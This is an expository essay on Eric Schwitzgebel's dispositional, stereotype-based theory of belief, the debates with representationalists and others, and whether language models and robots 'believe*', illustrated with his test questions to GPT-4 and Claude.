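# Schwitzgebel's Dispositional Account of Belief and Whether Language Models Believe

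## What Schwitzgebel says belief is

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude a person has toward whatever they take to be true. Most beliefs are mundane, such as the belief that a coffee mug is on the desk, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways typical of someone who believes it. Many other philosophers instead explain belief as a record stored in the mind. On Schwitzgebel's account, a person can have some of these dispositions and lack others, and so be somewhere between believing and not believing.

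The question now also arises for large language models, which *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) describes as programs that developers train first to predict text and then to produce text that people find desirable. A model will readily write that Paris is the capital of France. Whether it believes this depends on what belief is, and Schwitzgebel developed his account with humans in mind.

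### Dispositions and stereotypes

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions. Salt is disposed to dissolve in water even while it is dry. Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, combines this notion with that of a stereotype, which he adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A stereotype is a cluster of properties that people tend to associate with a thing. Stripes and four legs belong to the stereotype of a tiger, though a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. A dispositional stereotype is a stereotype whose properties are all dispositions. The stereotype for being hot-tempered includes getting angry at small provocations and cooling off slowly after a fight.

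Beliefs have stereotypes of this sort too. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will tend to say so when asked, to go to the fridge when they want a beer, and to offer one to a thirsty guest. These are behavioural dispositions. The same person might say silently to themselves that there is beer in the fridge, and would feel surprise on opening it and finding none. Schwitzgebel calls these phenomenal dispositions, meaning tendencies to have certain conscious experiences. Cognitive dispositions are tendencies to enter another mental state, such as concluding that there is beer in the house. Some dispositions are of more than one kind, such as the tendency to search anxiously through the shelves when the beer seems to have run out, which is partly behaviour and partly feeling.

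No one could list every disposition in the stereotype for a belief, but people don't need a list made in advance to apply the stereotype. Few people have considered whether Ed's bowling ball is stuffed with custard, yet anyone can say roughly how a person who believed it would behave. Some dispositions are central to a stereotype and others are marginal, and people will disagree a little about which are which, as they would about what makes a typical chair.

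On this account, to believe something is to match its stereotype "to an appropriate degree and in appropriate respects". A person with all the dispositions in the stereotype believes it, and a person with none does not. In between, the word "believes" fits better the more of the dispositions a person has and the more central they are. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. This is true even of a feeling of inner assent, because people sometimes assent to sentences they don't understand or deceive themselves.

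What counts as "appropriate" depends on why someone is asking. Schwitzgebel imagines a child who has read and remembers that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620, but who isn't sure whether the Pilgrims were religious refugees, warriors or Native Americans. A teacher predicting her score on a quiz about dates can fairly say she believes that they landed there in 1620. Saying so would mislead in another conversation. The most useful description of the child's state of mind changes between the two cases, though her state of mind is the same.

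Much of this comes from Gilbert Ryle, whose book *The Concept of Mind* (1949) treated much of mental life as dispositional. In Ryle's example, a person who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and agree when others say so, but will also skate warily, shudder, and imagine possible disasters. Philosophers usually remember Ryle as a behaviourist who wanted to translate all talk about minds into talk about behaviour. But because Ryle included the shudders and imagined disasters, Schwitzgebel counts him, "perhaps a bit optimistically", as the first, though wavering, ally of his view.

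Schwitzgebel isn't interested in translating talk of belief into talk of behaviour, so he can give experience a full place in his account. This helps with some old counterexamples. Galen Strawson imagined "weather watchers", creatures that have beliefs and desires about the weather but are unable by nature to act on them. A theory based on behaviour alone has trouble accounting for their beliefs. For Schwitzgebel, the weather watchers still have the right experiences and draw the right conclusions, and their incapacity excuses the missing behaviour.

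### When a missing response doesn't count

Excuses matter because believers often fail to do the typical thing. Suppose Joe believes there is beer in his fridge but is stingy with it. When a thirsty guest arrives, Joe offers nothing and denies having any. No one who understood the situation would conclude that Joe has forgotten the beer. The dispositions in a stereotype hold only when other things are equal (*ceteris paribus*), and here they are not, because Joe wants to keep his beer. His failure is therefore excused and does not count against the belief at all. Joe would also be excused if he were physically unable to do the typical thing, or if his voice would set off a bomb.

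Suppose instead that Joe denies having beer when he isn't lying, has understood the question and faces no threat. We would naturally conclude that he doesn't realise the beer is there. He gives the guest the same answer as stingy Joe, but he will probably depart from the stereotype in many other ways. Stingy Joe departs from it in only a few ways, since he still thinks to himself about the beer and will go to the fridge once the guest has left.

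Schwitzgebel doubts that there is a rule for deciding when an excuse is good. He admits that calling an excuse good when the deviation leaves the general pattern intact only repeats what "other things being equal" already meant. He finds the same looseness in other useful generalisations. For example, traffic on the Los Angeles freeways slows at around five on weekdays, unless it is a holiday or a freak snowstorm has made the roads impassable, and people use that claim without listing every exception.

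With enough excuses, one could credit anybody with any belief. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, accepts that excuses must have limits and suggests rejecting an excuse if admitting it would undermine the usefulness of the generalisation. This rough test leaves a lot to judgment. Excuses are also easier to find for behaviour than for experience. A threat can stop Joe from speaking, but it is hard to imagine him fully believing that there is beer in the fridge and feeling no surprise when he finds none.

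### Getting rid of the circle

Cognitive dispositions raise a different problem, because describing one belief can mean mentioning another. For example, part of believing that there is beer in the fridge is being ready to believe that there is beer in the house. In 2002 Schwitzgebel accepted this circularity because it is vicious only if the aim is to explain belief entirely in other terms, which was not his aim.

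More recently, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel has pointed to a way out, a method named after Frank Ramsey that David Lewis set out in 1972. One first writes a single statement of how all the mental states in question connect with each other, with behaviour and with experience. One then replaces every word such as "belief" or "intention" with a numbered blank. A toy version might read, "There are three states such that anyone in state 1 tends to be surprised if the fridge has no beer, anyone in both states 1 and 2 tends to enter state 3, and anyone in state 3 tends to walk to the fridge." State 1 is recognisably the belief that there is beer in the fridge, state 2 the desire for one and state 3 the intention to fetch it, though the statement uses none of those words and identifies each state by its connections to the other states,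 to behaviour and to experience.

A realistic statement would be enormously longer, and Schwitzgebel claims only that the thing could ideally be done in principle. Still, it makes clear what he takes to be basic. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causal roles, have typically hoped to end up with nothing but physical inputs and outputs. Schwitzgebel's network ends in behaviour *and* conscious experience. (Remove the experience as well, and what remains is close to what he calls belief*, a belief-like pattern defined without reference to consciousness.)

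### Two people in between

Some people fit only part of the pattern for a belief, and nothing excuses the missing part. Schwitzgebel describes Ellen, who took four years of Spanish at high school. She sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she has come across words like *anarquista*, which is masculine when the anarchist is a man, and she uses them correctly. She would stop agreeing with the generalisation if such a word came to mind, but usually none does.

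Ellen is disposed to assert the rule and to feel confident in doing so, but not to follow it consistently when she speaks or to stand by it once she thinks of an exception. We can say she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but not if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes of grammatical gender. It is most careful to describe her mix of dispositions, and Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have done so, there is nothing left to find out about what she "really" believes.

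Ellen can be quite confident of the rule in one situation and quite confident in rejecting it in another, so a single level of confidence, such as 60 per cent, does not describe her. A person who is unsure how an election will go, by contrast, is unsure in almost any setting. Low confidence is only one way to be between believing and not believing. Forgetting is another, and it may not involve a steady decline in confidence either. Schwitzgebel gives the example of his old telephone number in Berkeley, where his confidence depends on how someone asks for it. Soon after moving he could recite it easily, by the time of writing he needed a prompt, and later he might only be able to pick it out from a set of choices.

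The better-known case is Juliet, a white philosophy professor whom Schwitzgebel describes as an implicit racist. She has studied the research on race and intelligence, finds the case for equality compelling, and sincerely says so, but her spontaneous reactions conflict with that view.

| Kind of disposition | Where Juliet fits the stereotype for believing in equality | Where she departs from it |
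|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Argues for equality, coherently and often | Shows bias against black students when she grades and leads discussion |
| Cognitive | Judges the races equal whenever she considers the question | Needs more evidence before she concludes that a black job applicant is intelligent |
| Phenomenal | Feels genuine conviction in making that judgment | Feels more surprise when a black student makes an insightful comment |

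Juliet may know all this about herself and be trying to change. Other philosophers give firmer verdicts than Schwitzgebel on what people like her believe. Aaron Zimmerman's view implies that she believes in equality but fails to live up to it. David Hunter's implies that she believes the opposite of what she professes. Tamar Gendler credits her with the egalitarian belief and attributes her contrary reactions to a more primitive, habitual state, which Gendler calls "alief". Schwitzgebel objects that these verdicts favour either what Juliet says and reasons or how she spontaneously reacts, when the two are too entangled to separate. Darrell Rowbottom proposes that in some such cases the person's belief flips back and forth, but this leaves unclear what Juliet believes when she isn't thinking about race, such as while mowing the lawn.

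Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that Juliet believes in equality or that she doesn't. He distinguishes belief from judgment, the passing event of affirming that something is true. Juliet's judgment is wholehearted, but her other dispositions don't all fit it. He acknowledges the awkward consequence that she doesn't fully believe the truth, even though she isn't ignorant of it and needs no further argument to convince her. But two black students whom she has treated unfairly wouldn't seem mistaken if they told each other that she doesn't really think black people are as smart as white people.

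A few stray reactions would not be enough to put someone in between believing and not believing. Schwitzgebel says that a man trembling on a glass floor high above the ground still believes the floor will hold him, because his fear affects only a narrow range of his dispositions. Juliet's contrary reactions are spread more widely, turning up in her classroom, on hiring committees and in conversations with cashiers.

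### Belief as a surface property

In *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, Schwitzgebel (2012) argues that having a belief is structurally like having a personality trait. To be an extravert is to enjoy parties and meeting new people, to talk a lot, to take the lead in company, and so on, other things being equal. Few people are extraverts in every respect. If a man is talkative with friends and silent at work, no one supposes that a hidden fact inside him must settle whether he is an extravert. We describe when he talks and when he doesn't, and Schwitzgebel would treat Ellen and Juliet the same way.

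The comparison also illustrates the more general thesis behind the account, which Schwitzgebel calls superficialism. A superficialist about a property holds that whether something has it depends entirely on fairly obvious facts about that thing, not on deeper, less observable ones. A superficialist about cats might say that anything that looks and acts enough like a cat is a cat, whatever its DNA or ancestry. Superficialism about belief is the view that believing something consists entirely in such surface facts, rather than merely being accompanied by them.

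Schwitzgebel counts experience and inference as part of the surface, along with outward behavior, so he calls his position liberal dispositionalism (or phenomenal dispositionalism). Brain states and low-level cognitive architecture lie below the surface. They matter because something has to sustain the dispositions, but on his view any architecture that robustly did so would serve as well as a human one.

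### The main alternatives

Behaviourism is a narrower form of superficialism. Behaviourists hold that believing something is just being disposed to behave outwardly in certain ways, including in speech, whatever the believer feels. The standard objection, which goes back to Roderick Chisholm in 1957, is that behaviour depends on a person's other beliefs and desires too. Someone who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they think umbrellas keep off the rain and they want to stay dry.

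Interpretationists, most prominently Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, also start from observable behaviour, but they hold that a system has the beliefs an interpreter would attribute to it to make the best sense of what it does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heddy boards up her windows, stocks up on provisions and makes certain phone calls. An interpreter can see the pattern in these actions by supposing that she believes a hurricane may be coming. Dennett accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine would have beliefs by this standard.

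In *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, Schwitzgebel defines representationalism, a theory of depth, as the view that a person believes something when an inner representation with the right content plays the right causal role in their thinking. Jerry Fodor, one of its best-known defenders, took these representations to be sentences in an innate language of thought, and philosophers often speak loosely of a sentence sitting in someone's "belief box". On the simplest version of this view, a person who believes there is beer in the fridge retrieves the stored representation when asked and answers yes. The blog post *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022) explains that a superficialist can accept that human minds work this way. Schwitzgebel would still say that the dispositions make the person a believer, whereas a representationalist would say that the stored representation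 does.

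## How Schwitzgebel applies the account to language models

If belief is a matter of surface dispositions, we should be able to tell whether a language model believes anything from how it tends to respond, without knowing how it works inside. Schwitzgebel started from this thought in his blog post *How We Will Decide that Large Language Models Have Beliefs* (30 November 2023).

Schwitzgebel had trouble applying all three kinds of disposition to language models. He credited them only with producing text, so even if that counts as behaviour, they couldn't do other things a believer might do, such as go to the fridge. They presumably weren't conscious, in which case they had no phenomenal dispositions. Cognitive dispositions were harder to judge, because he thought we "might after all need to crack open the hood" to know whether a model draws the conclusions a believer would, and a superficialist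 would rather not do that. It isn't clear that looking inside would settle the matter either. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that the usual methods for matching a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour.

Schwitzgebel's solution was to propose a new dispositional stereotype for language models, belief*, which leaves out experience. Such stereotypes can change, and people sometimes invent new ones. The concepts of the narcissist and the extravert date only from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and "implicit racism" is more recent still. In the 2023 version of belief*, text is the only behaviour that counts. Belief* still includes cognitive dispositions, but we infer them from behaviour, as people did with each other before scientific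 psychology existed.

### The conditions for belief*

In his later article on superficialism and robots, Schwitzgebel suggests that a language model believes* a statement P if:

- it would consistently give P, or something to the same effect, when asked directly;
- it would often bring in P when P bears on something else it is writing, such as an answer to a question about Q that P helps to settle;
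- it would rarely deny P or write what a reader would take for an admission of ignorance about P, and would rarely deny anything that plainly follows from P and its other beliefs*;
- when P and its other beliefs* plainly imply Q, and the truth of Q matters to what it is about to write, it will commonly write Q or enter a state that makes it readier to write Q later;
- these dispositions are fairly stable unless new evidence against P turns up.

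Schwitzgebel says that more conditions could be added to the list. He regards the vagueness of words like "often" and "rarely" as an advantage, since our concepts of personality traits are vague too. The list defines belief* partly in terms of belief* itself, but he can remove this circularity by Ramsey's method, as he does for belief.

The 2023 list had no stability condition, although Schwitzgebel was already complaining that models abandoned their answers too easily. He also changed the logic of the condition about denials. Denying statements that *follow from* P now counts against a model, whereas the original condition concerned statements that *imply* P.

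Let P be the statement that Paris is the capital of France. "Paris is the capital of both France and Belgium" implies P, but anyone who knows some geography will deny it. On the original wording, a model's correct denial of this falsehood would have counted against its believing* P. Such cases are easy to produce, because joining P to any false statement makes another false statement that implies P. By contrast, P and the statement that Paris is on the Seine together imply that the capital of France is on the Seine. A model that denies this conclusion can't consistently believe* both statements, so the denial is some evidence that it doesn't.

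### Elements, breakfast and pills

For his favourite test question, Schwitzgebel asks which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. Manganese has atomic number 25, so the answer is cobalt, number 27. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023, it answered iron, number 26, and then switched without explanation to technetium, number 43. A person who misremembered the table might firmly believe that the answer was iron. GPT-4 didn't answer consistently, so Schwitzgebel concluded that it had no belief* on the matter, true or false.

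On 11 March 2025 Schwitzgebel tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It first answered iron, then reasoned that the element must have atomic number 27 and said that element 27 was iron. It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and finished by naming cobalt. The reply contains all the information needed to work out the answer, but the model answered iron before combining that information and contradicted itself within a few lines, so it falls short on both consistency and inference. On other attempts its answer was simply right or simply wrong.

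A belief* must be stable, and ChatGPT 4.5's answers about whether waffles are better than eggs were not. It sometimes favoured waffles, sometimes favoured eggs, and sometimes wouldn't choose unless pressed. In 2023, Schwitzgebel had found that he could coax a model into an opinion on this question and then easily coax it out again. Coaxing provides no evidence about which breakfast is better, so a model whose answer changes in response had no belief* to begin with. People waver on such questions too, and we would say that someone who wavered this much had no settled opinion.

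GPT-4 did better when asked about the capital of France. It rejected Schwitzgebel's suggestion that the capital was Nice. When he asked about a trip for someone avoiding the capital, it proposed places other than Paris, so it was using the fact as well as repeating it. In 2023 he thought GPT-4 might believe* that Paris is the capital of France. In the article he is somewhat more confident about such common knowledge, but still denies that models of the time met the conditions in general.

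OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced all these models with far more capable ones, so the older models' difficulties with manganese are poor evidence about what models believe* now. Schwitzgebel expected models to become more consistent, and by one newer measure they have. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that highly capable models are coherent enough that attributing beliefs to them predicts their decisions well. Models will still be inconsistent on some topics, and Schwitzgebel doesn't think any sharp line separates these from the topics on which they have beliefs*. He recommends asking whether the description is good enough for the purpose at hand, as the teacher did with the child who knew when the Pilgrims landed but not who they were.

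His last case is an imagined robot that helps a nurse. It leaves a client's pills in a drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. The set-up is similar to the false-belief task, which psychologists use to test whether young children understand that a person who hasn't seen an object moved will look for it in the old place. At pill time the robot, which hasn't seen the pills moved, rolls to the drawer, and we would naturally explain this by saying that it thinks they are there. If it is sophisticated enough, it will also tell others that the pills are there and, if it finds the drawer empty, ask whether somebody has moved them and start a search or call for help. At the least, it won't hold out an empty hand to the client. These behaviors go well beyond text, and by the time of the article Schwitzgebel had widened belief* to cover what robots do as well as what models write.

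### Two verdicts, and a missing asterisk

Suppose that this robot has no experiences. It goes to the right place and draws the right conclusions, but it feels no surprise when it finds the drawer empty. On Schwitzgebel's account, it is at best in between believing and not believing, because it has a large part of the stereotype for belief but completely lacks another large part. It can still fully believe*, because belief* does not require feeling surprise. The same two conclusions apply, more tentatively, to language models without bodies: they are at best in-between believers, but they may fully believe* some things, such as that Paris is the capital of France.

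Whether these systems believe anything depends on whether they are conscious, and Schwitzgebel has become more guarded about that. In 2023 he presumed that models had no experiences. In the article he still reports a strong consensus that they have little or none, but he thinks this consensus may soon break down and that researchers will then be unable to settle the question for a long time. A robot that did have the right experiences could believe in the full sense. A behaviourist could ignore consciousness and would only have to decide which behaviour counts. A model that only writes could never believe anything if belief requires bodily action, but perhaps could if verbal behaviour is enough. Schwitzgebel includes experience in his account because he thinks that when we ask what people believe, we care about their inner lives as well as their conduct.

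Schwitzgebel doubts, though, that people will keep the two verdicts apart in conversation, because an asterisk is hard to pronounce. Staff who work with the robot will want to know whether it "knows" where the pills are, and he predicts that they will stretch the old words until the new use seems literal. Asking whether robots "really believe" will then sound like "a philosopher's quibble". The quotation marks in the article's title refer to this expected change in the meaning of "belief". He expects that people who still want to talk about consciousness in robots will need other words for it.

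Some researchers already use "belief" without the asterisk. The AI safety paper *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest AI system as one that accurately reports its beliefs, which are represented formally as a causal model of the world. Others still object to the word. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts a talk on medical decisions by language models where someone in the audience protested as soon as the speaker mentioned the models' "reported beliefs". The speaker replied that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

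Chris Jenson, a reader of Schwitzgebel's 2023 post, thought the forecast was probably right and found it worrying. "Belief" and "belief*" sound the same, so if philosophers talk about models' beliefs*, some listeners will think they mean beliefs in the full sense and start treating models as conscious too early. Jenson was most concerned about public debate, where this confusion could affect policy.

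People may be able to distinguish the two ideas without an asterisk. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models on the basis of ordinary practice, as long as we understand these states in undemanding terms, and urges more caution about consciousness. On that proposal, "belief" would mean something close to Schwitzgebel's belief*. But Jenson's worry is about what listeners will assume, and a careful definition in a philosophy paper won't help those who never read it. Schwitzgebel expects people to find other words for consciousness, but this doesn't entirely answer the worry, because they may not find them until the confusion has already caused some harm.

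The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko, whose book *Unreal Beliefs* prompted Schwitzgebel's article, also replied. According to Studia Semiotyczne's *Unreal Beliefs* (2025), a special issue on the book, Posłajko holds that beliefs exist but are not real. We can truly say that someone believes something, but beliefs are not a natural kind, a category that exists independently of how we describe things. He also thinks that ordinary people wrongly take beliefs to be stored inner causes of behaviour, whereas Schwitzgebel finds both deep and superficial strands in the ordinary concept. Schwitzgebel argued that someone with Posłajko's view should welcome the new way of talking about robots, since on that view no hidden fact about belief rules it out.

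Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, answers that this is too hasty. He argues that a superficialist should be able to say that a system only seems to believe, and can do so by requiring a richer set of dispositions. He imagines a cross between a chatbot and a robot vacuum cleaner that answers questions, argues for its answers and steers itself toward goals set by someone else. It has no plans or motivations of its own, and he doubts that it is a true believer. He adds that we should ask both whether we could call robots believers and whether doing so would serve our social and moral aims. Posłajko overstates his disagreement with Schwitzgebel, who would grant a machine like this full belief* but not full belief. Still, the conditions for belief* don't mention wants or plans, and the nursing robot goes to the drawer only because someone has given it the job of delivering pills.

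### Contact with the world

Murray Shanahan, of Imperial College London, raised an objection before Schwitzgebel proposed belief*. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) imagines someone asking a friend, Bob, and then a chatbot which country is south of Rwanda. Both answer Burundi. Bob can look at a map, ask somebody who knows, or argue the point. The chatbot runs on a model of which words tend to follow which, and Shanahan denies that knowing this is the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, knowing that "little" tends to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing a fact about anything that twinkles. He argues that a system can't have any beliefs about the world we share unless it can update them in light of evidence from that world.

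A chatbot that wrote consistently about Paris and drew the right conclusions could meet Schwitzgebel's conditions even if it had no way to check anything. Since no single disposition is necessary for belief on his account, he could treat the missing disposition to check as one more gap in the pattern, though it seems a large one. A prisoner without books may be unable to look up the capital of France, but still has the disposition to do so, because he would look it up once free if the question came up. A chatbot that can only exchange text with its user lacks the disposition itself.

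Shanahan has since qualified the objection. The published version, *Talking about Large Language Models*, adds that a system able to consult outside sources gains a form of access to reality, which makes the word "belief" "a little less misleading". Both versions still recommend as much caution about robots as about chatbots, noting that the language models in the robots of the time had learned from text alone. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) explains that he was asking when we can use the word "belief" without caveats, not making a claim about what models fundamentally are. He thinks the word fits best where someone finds something out, for example by walking over to a pot to see whether it is full of water, and acts differently as a result. A simple chatbot can't go and look. The need for caution lessens gradually as systems gain vision, then the ability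 to fetch web pages or run code, and finally a body.

Many models now use tools like these routinely. A model working on a program can run it, read the error message, change its diagnosis of what was wrong and choose its next step based on what it found. Tools also make Schwitzgebel's stability condition easier to test. When a model has only the user's word to go on, it is hard to tell whether a change in its answer is a response to evidence or to pressure. A model that keeps its diagnosis when the user merely insists, but drops it when the program fails, behaves as the condition requires.

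This contact with the world is narrower than Bob's. A web search mostly returns more text, some of it false, and a correction made in one session may not carry over to the next unless something stores it. The nursing robot would come closer to Shanahan's scene with the pot, since it can open the drawer and see that the pills are gone.

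## Arguments about consciousness and inner structure

Schwitzgebel says the nursing robot is at best an in-between believer because it has no experiences. Some philosophers would drop the requirement of experience and call a robot like this a believer outright. Others think belief depends on how a mind works inside rather than on its dispositions.

### Must a believer be conscious?

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish narrow from wide dispositionalism. Narrow dispositionalists hold that a belief consists of dispositions to behave in certain ways and to enter certain other mental states. Wide dispositionalists, including Schwitzgebel, add dispositions to have certain experiences. Robert Stalnaker, a narrow dispositionalist, holds that someone who believes that it is raining is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy their desires if it were raining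 and their other beliefs were true.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply both views to language agents, which are language models placed in programs that let them store memories, plan and act. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues built in 2023 for a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent starts with a short text about its job, relationships and goals. The program records the agent's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream". The language model, GPT-3.5, rates the importance of these memories, picks out the relevant ones, draws general conclusions from them and writes a daily plan, which it can revise as things happen. One agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

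Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that, on the narrow view, these agents have beliefs. The best candidate for an agent's belief is a sentence in its memory stream, because the program makes the agent speak, act and reason as someone who believed that sentence would. An interpretationist should agree, since it would be hard to explain those conversations without mentioning the party.

They read Schwitzgebel as holding that an agent with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experiences is a borderline believer, and his later verdict on robots supports this reading. But they know of no argument from him that the wide view explains more than a narrow view that includes cognitive dispositions. Both views can answer the usual objections to theories based on behaviour alone. They add that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs while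 being unsure whether they were conscious.

Schwitzgebel has a partial answer in Galen Strawson's weather watchers, who have beliefs about the weather but can't act on them. Stalnaker identifies mental states by the part they play in explaining behaviour, so it is hard to see how his theory could pick out the beliefs of creatures that never act. Schwitzgebel can point to their experiences. But this shows only that experience can help make something a believer. A robot might still become one without it.

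Schwitzgebel offers a more direct defence in his article on robots, based on why we ascribe beliefs. You might want to know whether a friend thinks plaid dungarees are hideous so that you don't buy her a pair, but also so that you know what she is silently thinking about your new boyfriend, who wears them. Schwitzgebel argues that confidence, doubt, surprise and inner speech are too central to our interest in other people's beliefs to leave out.

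Schwitzgebel also considers cases where a person's experiences don't match what they say and do. Suppose someone calls plaid dungarees hideous and refuses to wear them, but feels delight whenever they see a pair. Or suppose they feel neither delight nor disgust, and instead hear the sound of a trumpet. He thinks most of us would become much less willing to say that this person finds dungarees hideous.

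It is less clear what this shows about a robot that feels nothing. Schwitzgebel grants that intuitions probably diverge about philosophers' "zombies", imaginary beings that behave just like people but have no experiences. The case of delight doesn't settle the matter. A person who feels delight partly fits the stereotype for the opposite belief, that dungarees are lovely, so we have two beliefs to choose between, whereas a zombie's lack of disgust doesn't suggest any rival belief.

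The trumpet is a better test, because hearing a trumpet isn't part of finding dungarees lovely. If we still hesitate, the missing disgust seems to be the reason. But we expect a conscious person to feel something about clothes they call hideous, and we don't expect that of a robot that never feels anything. The example also favours Schwitzgebel's view, since feeling is part of finding something hideous but has much less to do with believing that the pills are in the drawer.

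Schwitzgebel's case therefore rests mainly on what we care about, and that varies. A nurse may only want to know which drawer the robot will go to. Schwitzgebel already lets our purposes decide which dispositions matter, as with the teacher who cared only about a child's score on a history quiz. By that standard, the nurse could fairly say that the robot believes, and doesn't merely believe*, that the pills are in the drawer. Schwitzgebel has "no strong objection" to defending a purely behavioural view on practical grounds. He gives a good reason to consider experience when we ask what people believe, but a weaker reason to require it of every believer. The practical difference is also small, because what narrow dispositionalists call belief is close to what Schwitzgebel calls belief*.

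### The case for inner structure

Representationalists hold that even a complete list of dispositions would leave out what belief is. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Against dispositionalism*, argue that beliefs are relations to representations stored in the mind, and that psychological research should determine what those relations are.

One of Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's examples is card sorting. People asked to pick out the spades and clubs are faster and make fewer mistakes than people asked to pick out the cards that are neither diamonds nor hearts, even though the cards are the same. They attribute the difference to the form of each group's belief about the task, since the second group's belief contains negations, which take extra work to process. A dispositionalist can say that the second group is disposed to sort slowly, but this doesn't explain where the disposition comes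 from.

They also cite a 1959 experiment in which Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had people turn knobs for no purpose, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell others that the task was fun. Those paid $1 later said they had liked the task more than those paid $20 did. On the usual explanation, $20 was a good enough reason to lie but $1 was not, so the people paid $1 felt uncomfortable about having lied and relieved the discomfort by coming to believe that the task had been fun. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum take this to show that beliefs are inner states that follow psychological laws, many of which common sense would never predict.

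Schwitzgebel can accept these findings, since he denies only that the inner mechanisms are part of what belief *is*. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum argue that we should take belief to be whatever our best scientific explanations of it refer to. If representations explain how people reason and change their minds, then on this principle beliefs are representations.

They also explain Schwitzgebel's in-between cases by proposing that we store beliefs in separate fragments, which can contradict each other and which we draw on at different times. On this view, someone like Juliet has an egalitarian belief that guides her speech and planning, and a racist one that guides her less reflective behaviour. Similarly, when someone forgets something, the representation is often still there, but fewer processes can reach it.

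In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore and Botterill (2023) develop this answer by sorting the cases into kinds. A man who needs a prompt to recall that an old friend is called Konstantin has trouble accessing a belief. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but won't defend the idea in a debate, has conflicting beliefs. Ben reads an email saying that a bridge is closed and drives toward it the next morning anyway. A habit, or some other state that he isn't aware of, may be overriding his conscious belief. Moore and Botterill object that Schwitzgebel describes all three men as partly matching a stereotype and so misses what makes them different.

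Some of these differences show up in dispositions. If the man picks out "Konstantin" from a list, he has a disposition he would lack if he had lost the name entirely. Schwitzgebel can describe that disposition without saying where the name is stored, while representationalists offer an explanation of why the man needs the list. But Moore and Botterill also accept that there may be no clear answer to what someone really believes. This weakens Schwitzgebel's claim that only dispositionalists can handle in-between cases, but it also means Moore and Botterill often agree with him about the person as a whole.

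Moore and Botterill also object that most beliefs have no stereotype, because what we do depends on everything else in our minds. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would refuse to drink from it, but Socrates drank. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. might leap out of bed or go back to sleep. It is hard to say what someone would typically do because they believe that Napoleon died on St Helena, except perhaps say so if asked and if they wanted to be informative. Moore and Botterill think a "quiz-game version" of dispositionalism, which relies on such answers, gives a very thin account of belief.

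Schwitzgebel allows for unusual desires. A woman who thinks plaid dungarees are hideous might wear them to repel a suitor, and he counts her readiness to do so as part of that belief. Drinking hemlock likewise fits the belief that it is poison if the drinker has accepted a sentence of death. Moore and Botterill reply that a list of such cases would be endless. Schwitzgebel doesn't need a finite list, because people can recognise new cases as they come up. But people seem to do this by considering what would make sense given the belief's content, which gives some support to Moore and Botterill's view that the information comes first and the dispositions follow from it.

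The complaint about quiz games applies more strongly to text-only language models, because much of the evidence for their beliefs* consists of answers to questions. However, the conditions for belief* also cover inference.

### How many beers does Cynthia believe in?

Schwitzgebel argues that representationalists can't say which representations a believer has. In *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief* (2025), an excerpt from "Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!", he criticises the "industrial-strength" representationalism he associates with Fodor and Mandelbaum. On this view, someone who believes something normally has a representation with exactly that content. Each representation is either present or absent, and particular representations, rather than closely related ones, cause each action or inference.

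Schwitzgebel imagines Cynthia, who believes there are a few beers in her fridge. She presumably also believes that there are fewer than 100, fewer than 101, and so on without end, but she can't have stored all of these beliefs separately. Representationalists have therefore distinguished core beliefs, which a person stores, from tacit beliefs, which follow quickly from the core ones. If Cynthia has stored the information that there are four bottles of Lucky Lager in the fridge door, she can tacitly believe the rest.

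Even without the numbers, Schwitzgebel estimates that she has about a billion beliefs about the beer, differing in details such as its location, brand and price. Storing only one per cent of them would require ten million representations about one fridge. So nearly all beliefs are exceptions to the rule that a believer has a matching representation.

But counting everything that quickly follows from a core belief as a belief would credit people with too many beliefs. A number is divisible by 3 only if the sum of its digits is. Anyone who knows this can quickly work out that 112 is not divisible by 3, but most people don't believe it until they add up the digits.

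Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum proposed using response times to find out which beliefs a person has stored. Other things being equal, inference takes longer than retrieval, so someone who has stored the belief that there are eight planets should confirm that faster than they confirm that there are fewer than 127. Schwitzgebel doubts that anyone could separate this delay from the time it takes to process the words, and he sees no evidence for a sharp division between core and tacit beliefs.

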